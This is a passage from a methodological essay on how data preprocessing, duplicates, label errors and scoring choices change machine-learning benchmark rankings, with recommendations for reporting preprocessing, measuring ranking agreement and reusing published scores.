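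*Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz, 2026), by contrast, changes the data the models learn from. It tested 11 models with 16 reversible ways of preparing each series, such as replacing each value with its change from the previous time step. Models without built-in normalisation gained most, so a benchmark that only scales its data puts them at a disadvantage.

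### Duplicated records in graphs

Squirrel and Chameleon are two popular test sets for graph neural networks, which predict a label for each node of a graph from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Each node is a Wikipedia article, each edge is a link between articles, and the label is one of five levels of monthly traffic. Researchers used the two sets to test methods for graphs in which linked nodes often have different labels.

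In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023), Platonov and colleagues found that many of these nodes were copies, with the same neighbours and traffic. A random split can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. A method that can recognise a node by its exact list of neighbours can then predict the test node's label by repeating the training copy's label.

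Removing the duplicate nodes reduced Squirrel from 5,201 nodes to 2,223 and Chameleon from 2,277 to 890. On Squirrel, the accuracy of FSGNN, one of the leading specialised methods, fell from close to 70% to 35.9%. GCN, a much older and simpler method, stayed at about 39% and overtook it. All the methods had fewer nodes to train on, but GCN's steady accuracy suggests the smaller training set was not the main reason for FSGNN's fall.

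The new ranking is less certain than the old one because, on the cleaned Squirrel, the best method (FAGCN, with 41.1%) leads GCN by only 1.6 points, while scores vary by about 2 points between random splits. The cleaning did firmly establish that a lead of about 30 points had come from the copies.

### Wrong answers in the test set

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used a trained model to flag suspicious labels and asked crowd workers to check them. On average across the ten sets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, about 6% were wrong.

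They then scored 34 ImageNet models on only the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet-large fell from first place on the original labels to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The training set contains the same kinds of labelling mistakes as the test set, and the large models had probably learned to reproduce them, which raised their scores on the original test labels.

Mislabelled images are too rare in the whole test set to have this effect. Their share would have to rise by about six percentage points for ResNet-18 to overtake the larger ResNet-50. The study is therefore better evidence that label errors favour some models than that the ImageNet ranking was wrong.

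Test-set errors matter more when models are close to a perfect score. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 school-level maths word problems. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues released a cleaned version, GSM8K-Platinum, after inspecting the questions on which leading language models disagreed with the official answer. They removed 110 questions as ambiguous or faulty and corrected the answers to 10.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its extended-thinking mode, and Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 errors on the original set. On the cleaned set, they made 2 and 17. If each model gave the same answers in both evaluations, Claude was marked wrong on about 43 of the 120 faulty questions and Llama on only about 28. Llama's answers would then have matched the bad answer key more often, which was enough to hide the gap between the models.

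Cleaning may also leave faults behind. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that human reviewers had already screened, became the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or a sixth of the full set, had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so a model that had seen the original fix during training could pass where an equally able model that had not would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and did not publish a corrected ranking.

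### Resized and compressed images

Researchers often judge an image generator by its FID (Fréchet inception distance), where lower is better. They pass real and generated images through a fixed image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of features. With means μᵣ and μ_g and covariance matrices Σᵣ and Σ_g for the real and generated features,

FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½),

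where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The network accepts images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the code has to resize everything else first.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu studied that resizing step in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2022). The more an image is shrunk, the wider the area each new pixel should average over, but several common software libraries always average over the same few pixels. For example, if a row of pixels repeats black, white, white, black and is shrunk to a quarter of its length, the correct method returns mid-grey, but a fixed-width method that blends the two middle pixels of each group returns solid white. The recognition network therefore receives different images depending on the library, so the FID changes even though the generator is the same.

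The ranking of generators can change if the real and generated images go through different code, for example because a team downloads precomputed statistics for the real images. Suppose only one feature matters and the variances are equal, so the FID is the squared distance between two means. If the real images have mean 0, generator A mean 1 and generator B mean −2, A has the better FID, 1 against 4. If processing the real images with another library shifts their mean to −1 and the generated means stay the same, the scores swap and B has the better FID.

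Compression has a similar effect. Saving images as JPEGs discards fine detail that people hardly see but that affects the network's features. Parmar and colleagues found that when the real training images were JPEGs, compressing the generated images too could improve the FID, even though it made the pictures slightly worse. Their study mainly measures shifts in the score. A lead smaller than such a shift is therefore weak evidence that one method is better if the two teams saved or resized their images differently.

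### MRI scans that someone had already processed

An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, and software converts them into the image. Scans are faster if the scanner records only some of the frequencies, so researchers design methods that reconstruct the image from partial data. They test these methods by deleting part of a complete scan and comparing the reconstruction with the original.

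Shimron, Tamir and colleagues showed in *Implicit data crimes* (2022) how public data can spoil this test. Many databases hold processed images meant for other purposes, such as detecting disease. Some scanners fill the outer frequencies with zeros to make the image look sharper, and some databases store images as JPEGs. A researcher who converts such an image back into frequencies gets data that differ from what the scanner measured.

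Suppose the scanner measured a grid of 256 by 256 frequencies and the software padded it to 512 by 512. A test that keeps one in four points keeps 65,536, as many as the scanner measured. Reconstruction methods usually sample the centre of the grid most densely, and all the real measurements lie there, so the method may get most of them instead of the intended quarter. JPEG compression also helps the method, by removing fine detail that would have been hard to reconstruct.

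Shimron and colleagues tested three established methods: compressed sensing, dictionary learning and a deep network. All three appeared to improve as the data were more heavily processed, with reconstruction error falling by 25% to 48% in some cases. They processed the training and tuning data as well as the test scans. The study set out to show that the scores were too good rather than that the methods' ranking could reverse, but unequal gains could reverse it. For example, if one method's error fell by 25% from 0.10 and another's fell by 48% from 0.12, they would end at 0.075 and 0.062.

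### Intrusion detectors scored on different events

After breaking into one computer, an attacker usually moves to others in the same network. Detectors of this lateral movement learn what normal connections look like and flag unusual ones. Most researchers test them on two collections of logs. LANL covers 58 days in a real network of about 16,000 computers, and OpTC covers nine days in a simulated one. In both, a hired team carried out attacks.

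*On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) compares how earlier papers prepared these logs. On LANL, each of six detectors had a different test set. The Pikachu paper randomly dropped some uncompromised users, while the MLTracer paper kept only compromised ones. Three others kept only logins over NTLM, the protocol the attackers used. A defender could not apply such filters, because nobody knows in advance which accounts an attacker will use.

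Merging records is a less obvious problem. Detectors such as Euler and Argus divide time into snapshots and combine all connections between the same two computers in a snapshot into one record. If two computers connect 1,000 times in one snapshot, a false alarm about them counts once after merging and 1,000 times without it. Longer snapshots also leave fewer records to test on, so a better score at a different snapshot length may come from the change in the test data rather than from a better detector.

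Larroche proposes scoring the original events instead of merged records. Detectors can still build their snapshots in different ways, but each event receives the anomaly score of the record that contains it, so the metrics for all detectors cover the same list of events. Larroche tested this with Euler and Argus at several snapshot lengths. For both detectors and both collections, average precision followed a different trend than it did on merged records. Because only the scoring differed, this is the study's clearest evidence that the choice between scoring events and scoring merged records affects the results.

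Larroche also re-ran three detectors, using the same events and labels for each. AUC is the chance that a random malicious event gets a higher anomaly score than a random harmless one. Average precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over alarm thresholds. Both are in per cent.

| Logs | Detector | AUC, original paper | AUC, same events | Average precision, original paper | Average precision, same events |
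|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANL | Pikachu | 94 | 78.3 | not reported | 0.00 |
| LANL | Euler | 99.1 | 98.0 | 5.23 | 0.02 |
| LANL | Argus | 99.8 | 98.4 | 32.27 | 0.09 |
| OpTC | Pikachu | 99 | 86.0 | not reported | 0.52 |
| OpTC | Euler | 88.8 | 84.3 | 8.8 | 0.51 |
| OpTC | Argus | 99.7 | 79.8 | 80.74 | 3.36 |

On LANL, the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. On OpTC, Argus drops from first to last by AUC, and Euler rises from a distant last place to roughly level with Pikachu. Larroche concludes that Argus no longer outperforms the others on OpTC, but its average precision is still more than six times theirs, so the best detector there now depends on the metric.

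Much of the fall in average precision comes from the smaller share of malicious events in the test data. A detector that guessed at random would have an average precision equal to that share, which was about 0.28% in Euler's original OpTC test and is 0.0037% in Larroche's. On LANL, only 702 of about 370 million events are malicious. Argus's average precision of 0.09% on LANL is therefore several hundred times better than guessing, but still useless to an analyst who has to read the alarms.

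Labels contribute too, because the OpTC logs do not mark individual events as malicious. The Pikachu and Euler papers counted all traffic from a compromised computer as an attack. Larroche counts about 25,000 such connections but could trace only 1,359 to the attackers, of which 249 were lateral movement. High scores under the old labels therefore came mostly from recognising the ordinary traffic of certain computers. On the lateral movements alone, all three detectors have AUCs of 43 to 53, about the same as guessing.

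The re-run does not completely isolate the effect of changing the test data. Larroche kept the settings that had worked best in the original papers, which may not suit the new data. Larroche also used a later, improved version of the Pikachu code.

### When the changed ranking is the better one

Some data preparations remove a fault, so the ranking they produce is closer to the one a user needs. A reversal of this kind does not show that rankings are arbitrary. A forecasting model has to handle the last windows of the test period as well as the first, and a graph method will rarely meet an exact copy of a training node with the same answer attached. In these cases there is a reason to prefer one ranking regardless of which method wins.

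A preparation step is easier to justify if it would also happen in real use. Dropping connections to computers outside the network meets this criterion, because lateral movement is by definition internal, but dropping the users whom nobody attacked does not, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. The criterion doesn't settle whether to score forecasts of the market total or of each customer, because both tasks are real and a firm may need both rankings.

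Cleaning can introduce bias if models help to choose what to clean. Vendrow and colleagues inspected the GSM8K questions that at least one leading model got "wrong", so a faulty answer that every model reproduced would have stayed in. Northcutt and colleagues also relied on a model to flag labels, and workers confirmed only about half of the flagged cases. A benchmark cleaned this way is probably still better than the original, but it may slightly favour models like those used for flagging.

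Cleaning can also leave too little data. Chameleon without its copies has 890 nodes, and accuracies on it vary by three or four points between random splits. The cleaned set is a fairer test than the faulty original, but it often can't separate the methods, whereas the original gave a clear ranking.

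## How to report preprocessing so that results can be compared

Two results tables can be compared only if both teams gave their methods the same records, prepared them in the same way and scored the proposals on the same scale. Most papers omit details that readers need to check this. These details are usually few, and the people who ran the experiments know them, so reporting them would solve much of the problem.

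### A record for one task

A good report lists the preprocessing steps in the order the code runs them, with the number of records left after each step. These counts help readers catch mistakes in the written description. For example, if Trabucco and colleagues had given the number of Ant robots in the visible training set, readers would have seen that it did not match the percentage in the text.

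The next table gives such a record for TF Bind 8 from the Design-Bench paper. The last column lists what someone rebuilding the task would still have to find out.

| Item | TF Bind 8 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Source | binding of every 8-letter DNA sequence to one human protein (SIX6), from a 2016 survey by Barrera and colleagues | release of the survey and version of the benchmark code |
| Hidden dataset | 65,792 records | only 65,536 sequences exist |
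| Cut-off | lowest-scoring 50% | treatment of ties at the median |
| Visible training set | 32,898 records | half of 65,792 is 32,896 |
| Best visible score | 0.439 | – |
| Encoding | 8 positions with 4 possible letters; logits for gradient ascent | the probabilities behind the logits |
| Scaling | z-scores, presumably from the visible set | whether the logits are scaled as well as the scores |
| Oracle | complete table of measurements, so no model error | error of the laboratory measurements |
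| Candidates | 128 per run, best and median, eight runs | – |
| Reporting scale | min–max over the hidden dataset | original unit of measurement |
| Tasks tried and dropped | GFP and UTR, because the methods scored alike | – |
| Scores | raw and normalised | the two disagree for COMs (0.945 and 0.973) |
| Hash of the visible set | none | the hash |

The 256 extra records are almost certainly the sequences that read the same on both strands of DNA, counted twice. Someone who generates all 65,536 sequences and keeps the lower half would train on 32,768 records, 130 fewer than the benchmark provides. The difference is unlikely to affect any method's results, but a careful reader would have to spend time confirming that. Adding the note "includes 256 duplicates" would be enough.

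For nine of the ten methods, the raw and normalised scores on TF Bind 8 are identical, so the lowest and highest hidden scores must be 0 and 1. Laboratory measurements rarely have exactly that range, which suggests that somebody rescaled them before the benchmark applied its own normalisation, a step not visible on the reporting scale.

The hash would show whether two teams have the same training set. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string. Sorting the rows differently or rounding the scores also changes the hash, so the record has to include the file format, for example one sequence and its score per line, sorted alphabetically by sequence, with scores to six decimals. If two hashes differ, the record count and the best visible score help to find out why.

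The best visible score should also appear next to the task's name wherever results are reported. Fadhel and colleagues also report results on TF Bind 8, but their methods train on the poorest 1% of the usual visible set, where the best score is 0.124. Without that score, a column headed "TF Bind 8" could refer to either their task or the usual one.

### Curves instead of single results

Readers can rebuild a comparison from a complete record, but they can't learn from it whether the ranking would hold at a different cut-off. Researchers can test this by rerunning every method at several cut-offs, such as the 20th, 35th, 50th, 65th and 80th percentiles, and changing nothing else. They can then plot each method's score against the cut-off in one graph, with the best visible score as an extra line, and each method's rank in another. The scores should use the hidden range, because the visible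 range changes with the cut-off. Each method should also keep the same rule for choosing its step size and number of steps, applied to the visible records.

A second set of runs can train the methods on the same number of records at every cut-off, to separate the effect of the records' quality from the effect of their quantity. On TF Bind 8, the lowest 20% contains about 13,158 records, so at each higher cut-off the methods would train on a random 13,158 of the records below it.

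Comparing methods at more than two settings shows whether their ranking changes suddenly or gradually. Islam and Mohammed scored the same 19 methods on the market total and on 5, 25, 125 and 625 groups of customers. By average rank, their firm's own method came 5th on the total, then 12th, 14th, 16th and 17th as the number of groups increased, so most of its fall came at the first split.

They also report that extending the forecasts from six months to twelve left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.98 and no method moving more than three places. Results like this are worth printing because readers can use them to judge which differences between papers they can ignore.

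### Measuring how far two rankings agree

With four methods, a reader can judge the curves by eye, but with twenty it helps to have a number. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If the rankings put C pairs of methods in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then for n methods without ties

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated rankings average 0.

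The ExPT experiment with a random 1% and the poorest 1% of the records supplies a small case. By median design, the methods ranked as follows:

- random 1%: ExPT, BONET, MINs, GP-qEI, BDI, COMs
- poorest 1%: ExPT, GP-qEI, MINs, COMs, BONET, BDI

Six methods make 15 pairs, and five of these change order. BONET drops behind MINs, GP-qEI and COMs, MINs drop behind GP-qEI, and BDI drops behind COMs. Tau is therefore (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. Two random orderings of six methods would agree at least this well 23% of the time, so tau is only a rough guide for such a short list.

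Tau also gives a swap at the bottom of the table as much weight as a swap at the top. Many readers will care more about whether the winner changed than about the value of tau, so authors should report that separately. Here, ExPT stayed first. Authors should also name the measure they use, since Spearman's correlation, which Islam and Mohammed use, is based on squared rank differences and comes to 0.49 for the same two rankings.

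Authors can also report the share of method pairs whose order reverses. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) does this for methods that infer which genes control which others. Changing the set of candidate gene pairs reversed 22 of 135 comparisons between two methods, or 16.3%, with a 95% interval from 11.0% to 23.4%. That interval matches the standard formula for 135 independent comparisons, but comparisons that share a method are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

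In the same analysis, the ranking reversed because restricting the candidates changed how well each method could tell true pairs from false ones. Restricting the candidates also raises the share of true pairs, but in every reversal this effect favoured the original leader, so normalising the metric for that share would not have prevented the reversals.

Each point on a curve needs an interval too, since methods can swap places by luck. With eight runs per method, a researcher can draw eight runs with replacement for each method, recompute the averages and ranks, repeat this a few thousand times, and report the share of draws in which each method comes first. Islam and Mohammed redrew their customers 2,000 times in this way, and the firm's method came 23rd of 25 in 1,992 of the draws. With only eight runs, the intervals will be approximate.

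Reporting of this kind is still rare, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers word claims of best performance. One exception it lists is the forecasting benchmark FEV-Bench, whose intervals show that the gaps between the top models are often too small to tell them apart.

### Steps that the description leaves out

Researchers can only vary the choices they know about, and authors leave out many steps they regard as routine. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, propose a way to deal with these omissions. They studied software that finds blur, folds, air bubbles and pen marks on scanned tissue slides, and had to rebuild their chosen detector from its published description because no code was available.

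For undocumented preprocessing, their protocol has three parts:

1. List every step that a working version needs but that a competent reader could not derive from the text.
2. Implement at least two defensible variants of each step and report the spread in the results.
3. Check whether the spread is the same for every subgroup.

The third part matters because a step can barely change the overall score and still distort the results for one group. The published description did not say how to restrict the detector to tissue, although an unrestricted detector raises many false alarms on the empty background. Moutselos and Maglogiannis kept areas that were strongly coloured or dark. This rule excluded 41.4% of the blurred area that the benchmark's annotators had marked, but only 2.6% of the air bubbles. The detector found 89.2% of the blurred area that remained, but the same predictions found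 52.7% of all the blurred area the annotators had marked.

A wider rule of the same kind would not help, because blur makes tissue both paler and brighter, and badly blurred tissue therefore fails both halves of the test. Moutselos and Maglogiannis therefore recommend naming the property that a filter acts on and asking whether the thing under study changes that property, which needs no computation. The same question applies to other filters in machine learning. For example, a minimum number of ratings per user filters on the property that makes light users hard to predict.

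They did not fully follow their own protocol. They measured only how much marked area their one tissue rule excluded, and never reran the detector with a second rule. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a lower bound on the effect.

One scoring choice in the study also affects its comparison with a rival detector, GrandQC, which marks an extra category, dark spots and foreign objects, that the benchmark does not score. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap with the annotations, GrandQC scores 0.755 if these marks count as artefacts and 0.691 if they do not. The rebuilt detector scored 0.688, so GrandQC seems to have a clear lead only if the marks count. Moutselos and Maglogiannis report both figures. With only 24 test slides, even the larger gap is within the uncertainty.

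For gradient ascent on TF Bind 8, the first part of the protocol would identify the conversion of letters into logits as a preprocessing choice. Running the method twice, with different probabilities for the observed letter, would test whether z-scoring removes the effect of that choice. If the results agree, later authors don't need to worry about it.

### Running every reasonable combination

Multiverse analysis varies all the choices together. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) defines a universe as one complete set of decisions leading from the research question to a result. The multiverse is the set of all valid universes, and running them shows how much the result depends on the decisions.

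Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, ranked 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients, using scores from an existing study of 18 datasets. They produced 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings by varying four choices: which datasets to include (9 options), the performance measure (2), what to do when a method fails to produce a result (4), and how to combine scores across datasets (4).

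Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and ten came last or joint last in at least one. A baseline that uses no information about the individual patient ranked as high as third. These results don't show that the ranking is arbitrary, because one method, Clinical Only, was first or second in about half of the combinations. Eight of the nine dataset options also include only 8 to 10 of the original 18 datasets, so part of the spread comes from having fewer datasets, which makes any ranking noisier.

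Varying choices together reveals interactions that changing one at a time can miss. The performance measure and the datasets had the largest effects. The other choices mattered much less under one of the two measures, the C-index, which scores only how well a method orders patients by risk. Varying them only under the other measure would have misled anyone who uses the C-index.

The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly. Seven choices with three options each give 2,187 combinations, whereas changing one choice at a time gives 15. But many choices can be varied without new training. On one Design-Bench task, ten methods with eight runs of 128 designs each produce 10,240 raw scores, which fit in a small file. If authors published this file for each task, anyone could try every combination of candidate percentile, normalisation range, task set and average in seconds. Changing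 cut-offs, encodings or scalings does require new runs, so it makes sense to change these one at a time and add a few joint changes where an interaction is likely, such as a stricter cut-off with a different step size.

Researchers have not settled on a way to present so many results. Most draw a histogram or a specification curve, which sorts the results by size and marks under each one the choices that produced it. Others fit a regression to see which choices explain most of the variation. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that such a regression can fit the results badly, which makes its estimates of each choice's importance wrong. For a benchmark, a table of how often each method ranks first, second and so on is a simple start.

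### Whether existing tools help

Conferences have asked authors for much of this information for years. NeurIPS made a reproducibility checklist compulsory in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of respondents to the organisers' survey found the answers useful for judging a submission.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences on language processing. Authors reported explaining all preprocessing steps and data exclusions in 91.4% of submissions with new datasets. Mancino and colleagues found that 39% of papers on recommender systems did not explain how they prepared their data. The fields and years differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some authors answer yes after writing only a sentence or two about preprocessing.

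Magnusson and colleagues find signs that the checklist helped. Authors who filled it in reported eight of ten items more often than was found in 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. This comparison is biased in the checklist's favour, because it compares authors' own answers with an outsider's check. At NeurIPS 2019, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. After the initial rise, reporting rates barely changed from one conference to the next. Authors who answered yes to every item had their submissions accepted less often than the overall trend predicted, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors had not filled in the form accurately.

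Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that most other tools have the same weakness. REFORMS, a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers agreed on, covers data leakage and evaluation design in more depth, but authors still fill it in themselves. Datasheets describe why and how a dataset was collected and what it contains, but cannot show that a particular experiment used it. Some conferences have committees of volunteers who run the authors' code. Keita and Homan cite a review of nearly 750 computer security papers, which found no statistically significant improvement in whether code was available or worked after conferences introduced these committees.

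Their own proposal is an independent service that signs a record of each run, including fingerprints of the code, the settings and the printed output. Changing a number would then invalidate the signature. For privacy, the service never reads the dataset and may record only its size and the structure of the pipeline, so it could not distinguish between two different training sets of 32,898 records. Authors could close this gap by having their program print the hash of the visible training set when it starts, since the signature covers the output.

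Croissant, a format from the MLCommons consortium, instead describes a dataset in a machine-readable file. The file can list the data files and their checksums, the fields, and the splits, so it could hold about half of the TF Bind 8 record. It would not capture what a method's own code does to the data after loading it, such as converting letters to logits.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors state how to produce each main figure and table, and an AI agent then runs the code and reports mismatches. In one example, the script ran successfully but its output differed from the audited paper's numbers, which a checklist could not have caught. Such an audit can confirm that the stated steps produce the stated results, but readers still have to judge whether those steps allow a fair comparison.

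Running the benchmark in a fixed software environment removes another source of differences. *Bencher* (Papenmeier and Nardi, 2025) puts each of 80 optimisation benchmarks, or each group of compatible ones, in its own environment, so that old benchmarks can keep the old software they need. The optimiser sends a design and receives a score. As described, daily automatic tests check that all the benchmarks run, and they would be more useful if they also compared the scores with stored values. Bencher provides a stable oracle but no fixed set of past records, so an offline benchmark would still need to document its cut-off.

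Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, propose a shared benchmark with numbered versions for statistical methods that are tested on simulated data. At present, the inventor of such a method usually also designs the simulations that test it. In the proposed benchmark, new methods and new simulations are added separately. Whoever adds a simulation runs all the existing methods on it, and whoever adds a method runs it on all the existing simulations. Offline optimisation could treat a new cut-off like a new simulation. Bartoš and colleagues have built a prototype for one statistical problem, correcting for publication bias, which shows that the idea is workable but not yet that it improves the choice of methods.

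They also raise the problem of reporting failed runs, which the TF Bind 8 record does not cover. If a method crashes mostly on the hardest datasets and the authors leave those runs out, its average improves. The record should therefore include the number of failed runs and how the authors scored them.

### Objections

The most obvious objection to using five cut-offs is that they need about five times as much computation as one. This is feasible for Design-Bench. All the original experiments finished within 96 hours on one server, so five cut-offs would take about 20 days. Leaving out NAS, the only task whose oracle needs a lot of computation, would shorten this considerably. In the pathology protocol, three of the four checks take minutes of processor time and the fourth takes one extra training run. A group with less computing power could rerun only the leading methods and its own, or add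 a single cut-off.

The small number of tasks is a more serious problem. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) estimates that rankings of anomaly detectors need about 200 datasets to be fairly stable. Offline optimisation has eight standard tasks, and most authors use five. Careful reporting can't make up for this shortage, but it can stop authors from treating small differences in average rank as real.

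When there are many datasets, a smaller selection may be enough. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for subsets that reproduce the ranking on the full collection. That ranking depends on the preprocessing, so a subset that works at one training-set cut-off would need testing at another.

One could also object that more variants give authors more chances to pick a flattering one, but authors already have this freedom, and nobody sees the variants they discard. Nießl and colleagues imitated a researcher who picks the best option for one decision and then for the next. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes. If authors publish every point on the curve, they can't hide the unfavourable ones. They can also choose the cut-offs by a simple rule before running anything, and keep the benchmark's standard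 cut-off as the headline result.

Registering the plan in advance helps but does not prove that the authors followed it. The signing service that Keita and Homan propose would also count every run made under it, including failed and interrupted ones, so a paper that reported one run out of forty would have to show the total. It could not count runs made elsewhere.

The strongest objection is that a single fixed standard already solves the problem. If everybody uses the same cut-off, scaling and tasks, results are comparable without any curves, and many discrepancies in offline optimisation arose because people departed from the standard or described it wrongly. These are good reasons to keep a standard.

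However, methods can overfit to a fixed standard. Dozens of teams have developed methods on the same few tasks with the same cut-offs. Even if no team tunes its settings with the oracle, researchers tend to publish the ideas that score well and abandon the rest, so the published methods gradually come to fit those tasks. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is in offline optimisation. A simple test would be to run the published methods at an unfamiliar cut-off, where the scores of methods fitted to the standard should drop more than those of methods that predate it.

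Papers can use both approaches. The standard setting gives one point that every paper shares, and the curve shows whether that point is typical. The maintainers can also release a new version with different cut-offs every few years and rerun the existing methods on it. Without those reruns, results on the old and new versions could not be compared.

### When to copy a score from another paper

Many papers, including the comparison of 25 methods by Qian and colleagues, copy most of their scores from earlier papers. Copying saves computation, and the inventors' own score for a method may be fairer than one from a rival's hasty rerun. But Papenmeier and Nardi point to two papers whose plots of the same baseline on the same Hopper benchmark have completely different scales, probably because the setups were inconsistent. Copying either result into the other paper would have made the comparison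 meaningless.

A copied score can stand in for a new run if these conditions hold:

1. The visible training sets have the same hash. If there is no hash, the code version, record count and best visible score should all match.
2. The same version of the oracle scored the designs.
3. The number of candidates and the candidate percentile are the same.
4. The raw scores are available, or the minimum and maximum behind the normalised ones.
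5. The earlier authors could tune the method only in ways that the new paper also allows.

The fourth condition guards against misprints. The normalised COMs score for TF Bind 8 in the Design-Bench paper places COMs fourth of the ten methods, but the raw score places them sixth.

Rerunning at least one of the copied methods is also wise. Plain gradient ascent scores 0.977 on TF Bind 8, with a standard deviation of 0.025 over eight runs, so the standard error of that average is 0.025/√8, or about 0.009. The average of eight new runs with the same setup should therefore usually be within about 0.025 of the published score. If it is, the other scores from the same table are probably safe to use. A larger gap means that something in the setup differs, and the copied scores should not be used until someone has found the difference.

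Even a validly copied score supports a weaker comparison than a new run. Moutselos and Maglogiannis give a 95% interval of 0.468 to 0.843 for their detector's score, because the score depends heavily on which slides are in the test. When they compared closely related versions of the detector on the same slides, the interval for the difference extended only about 0.015 either side of the estimate. Comparing slide by slide removes most of the variation, but it requires results for each slide, which papers rarely report. Even when two papers test the same slides, the gap between their scores reflects how each team implemented the method and the evaluation.

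Scores that fail one of the conditions can still be useful as background. Authors can print them, with their source, in a separate part of the table and leave them out of the average ranks. One unreliable row can change the average rank of every other method, including those the authors ran themselves.
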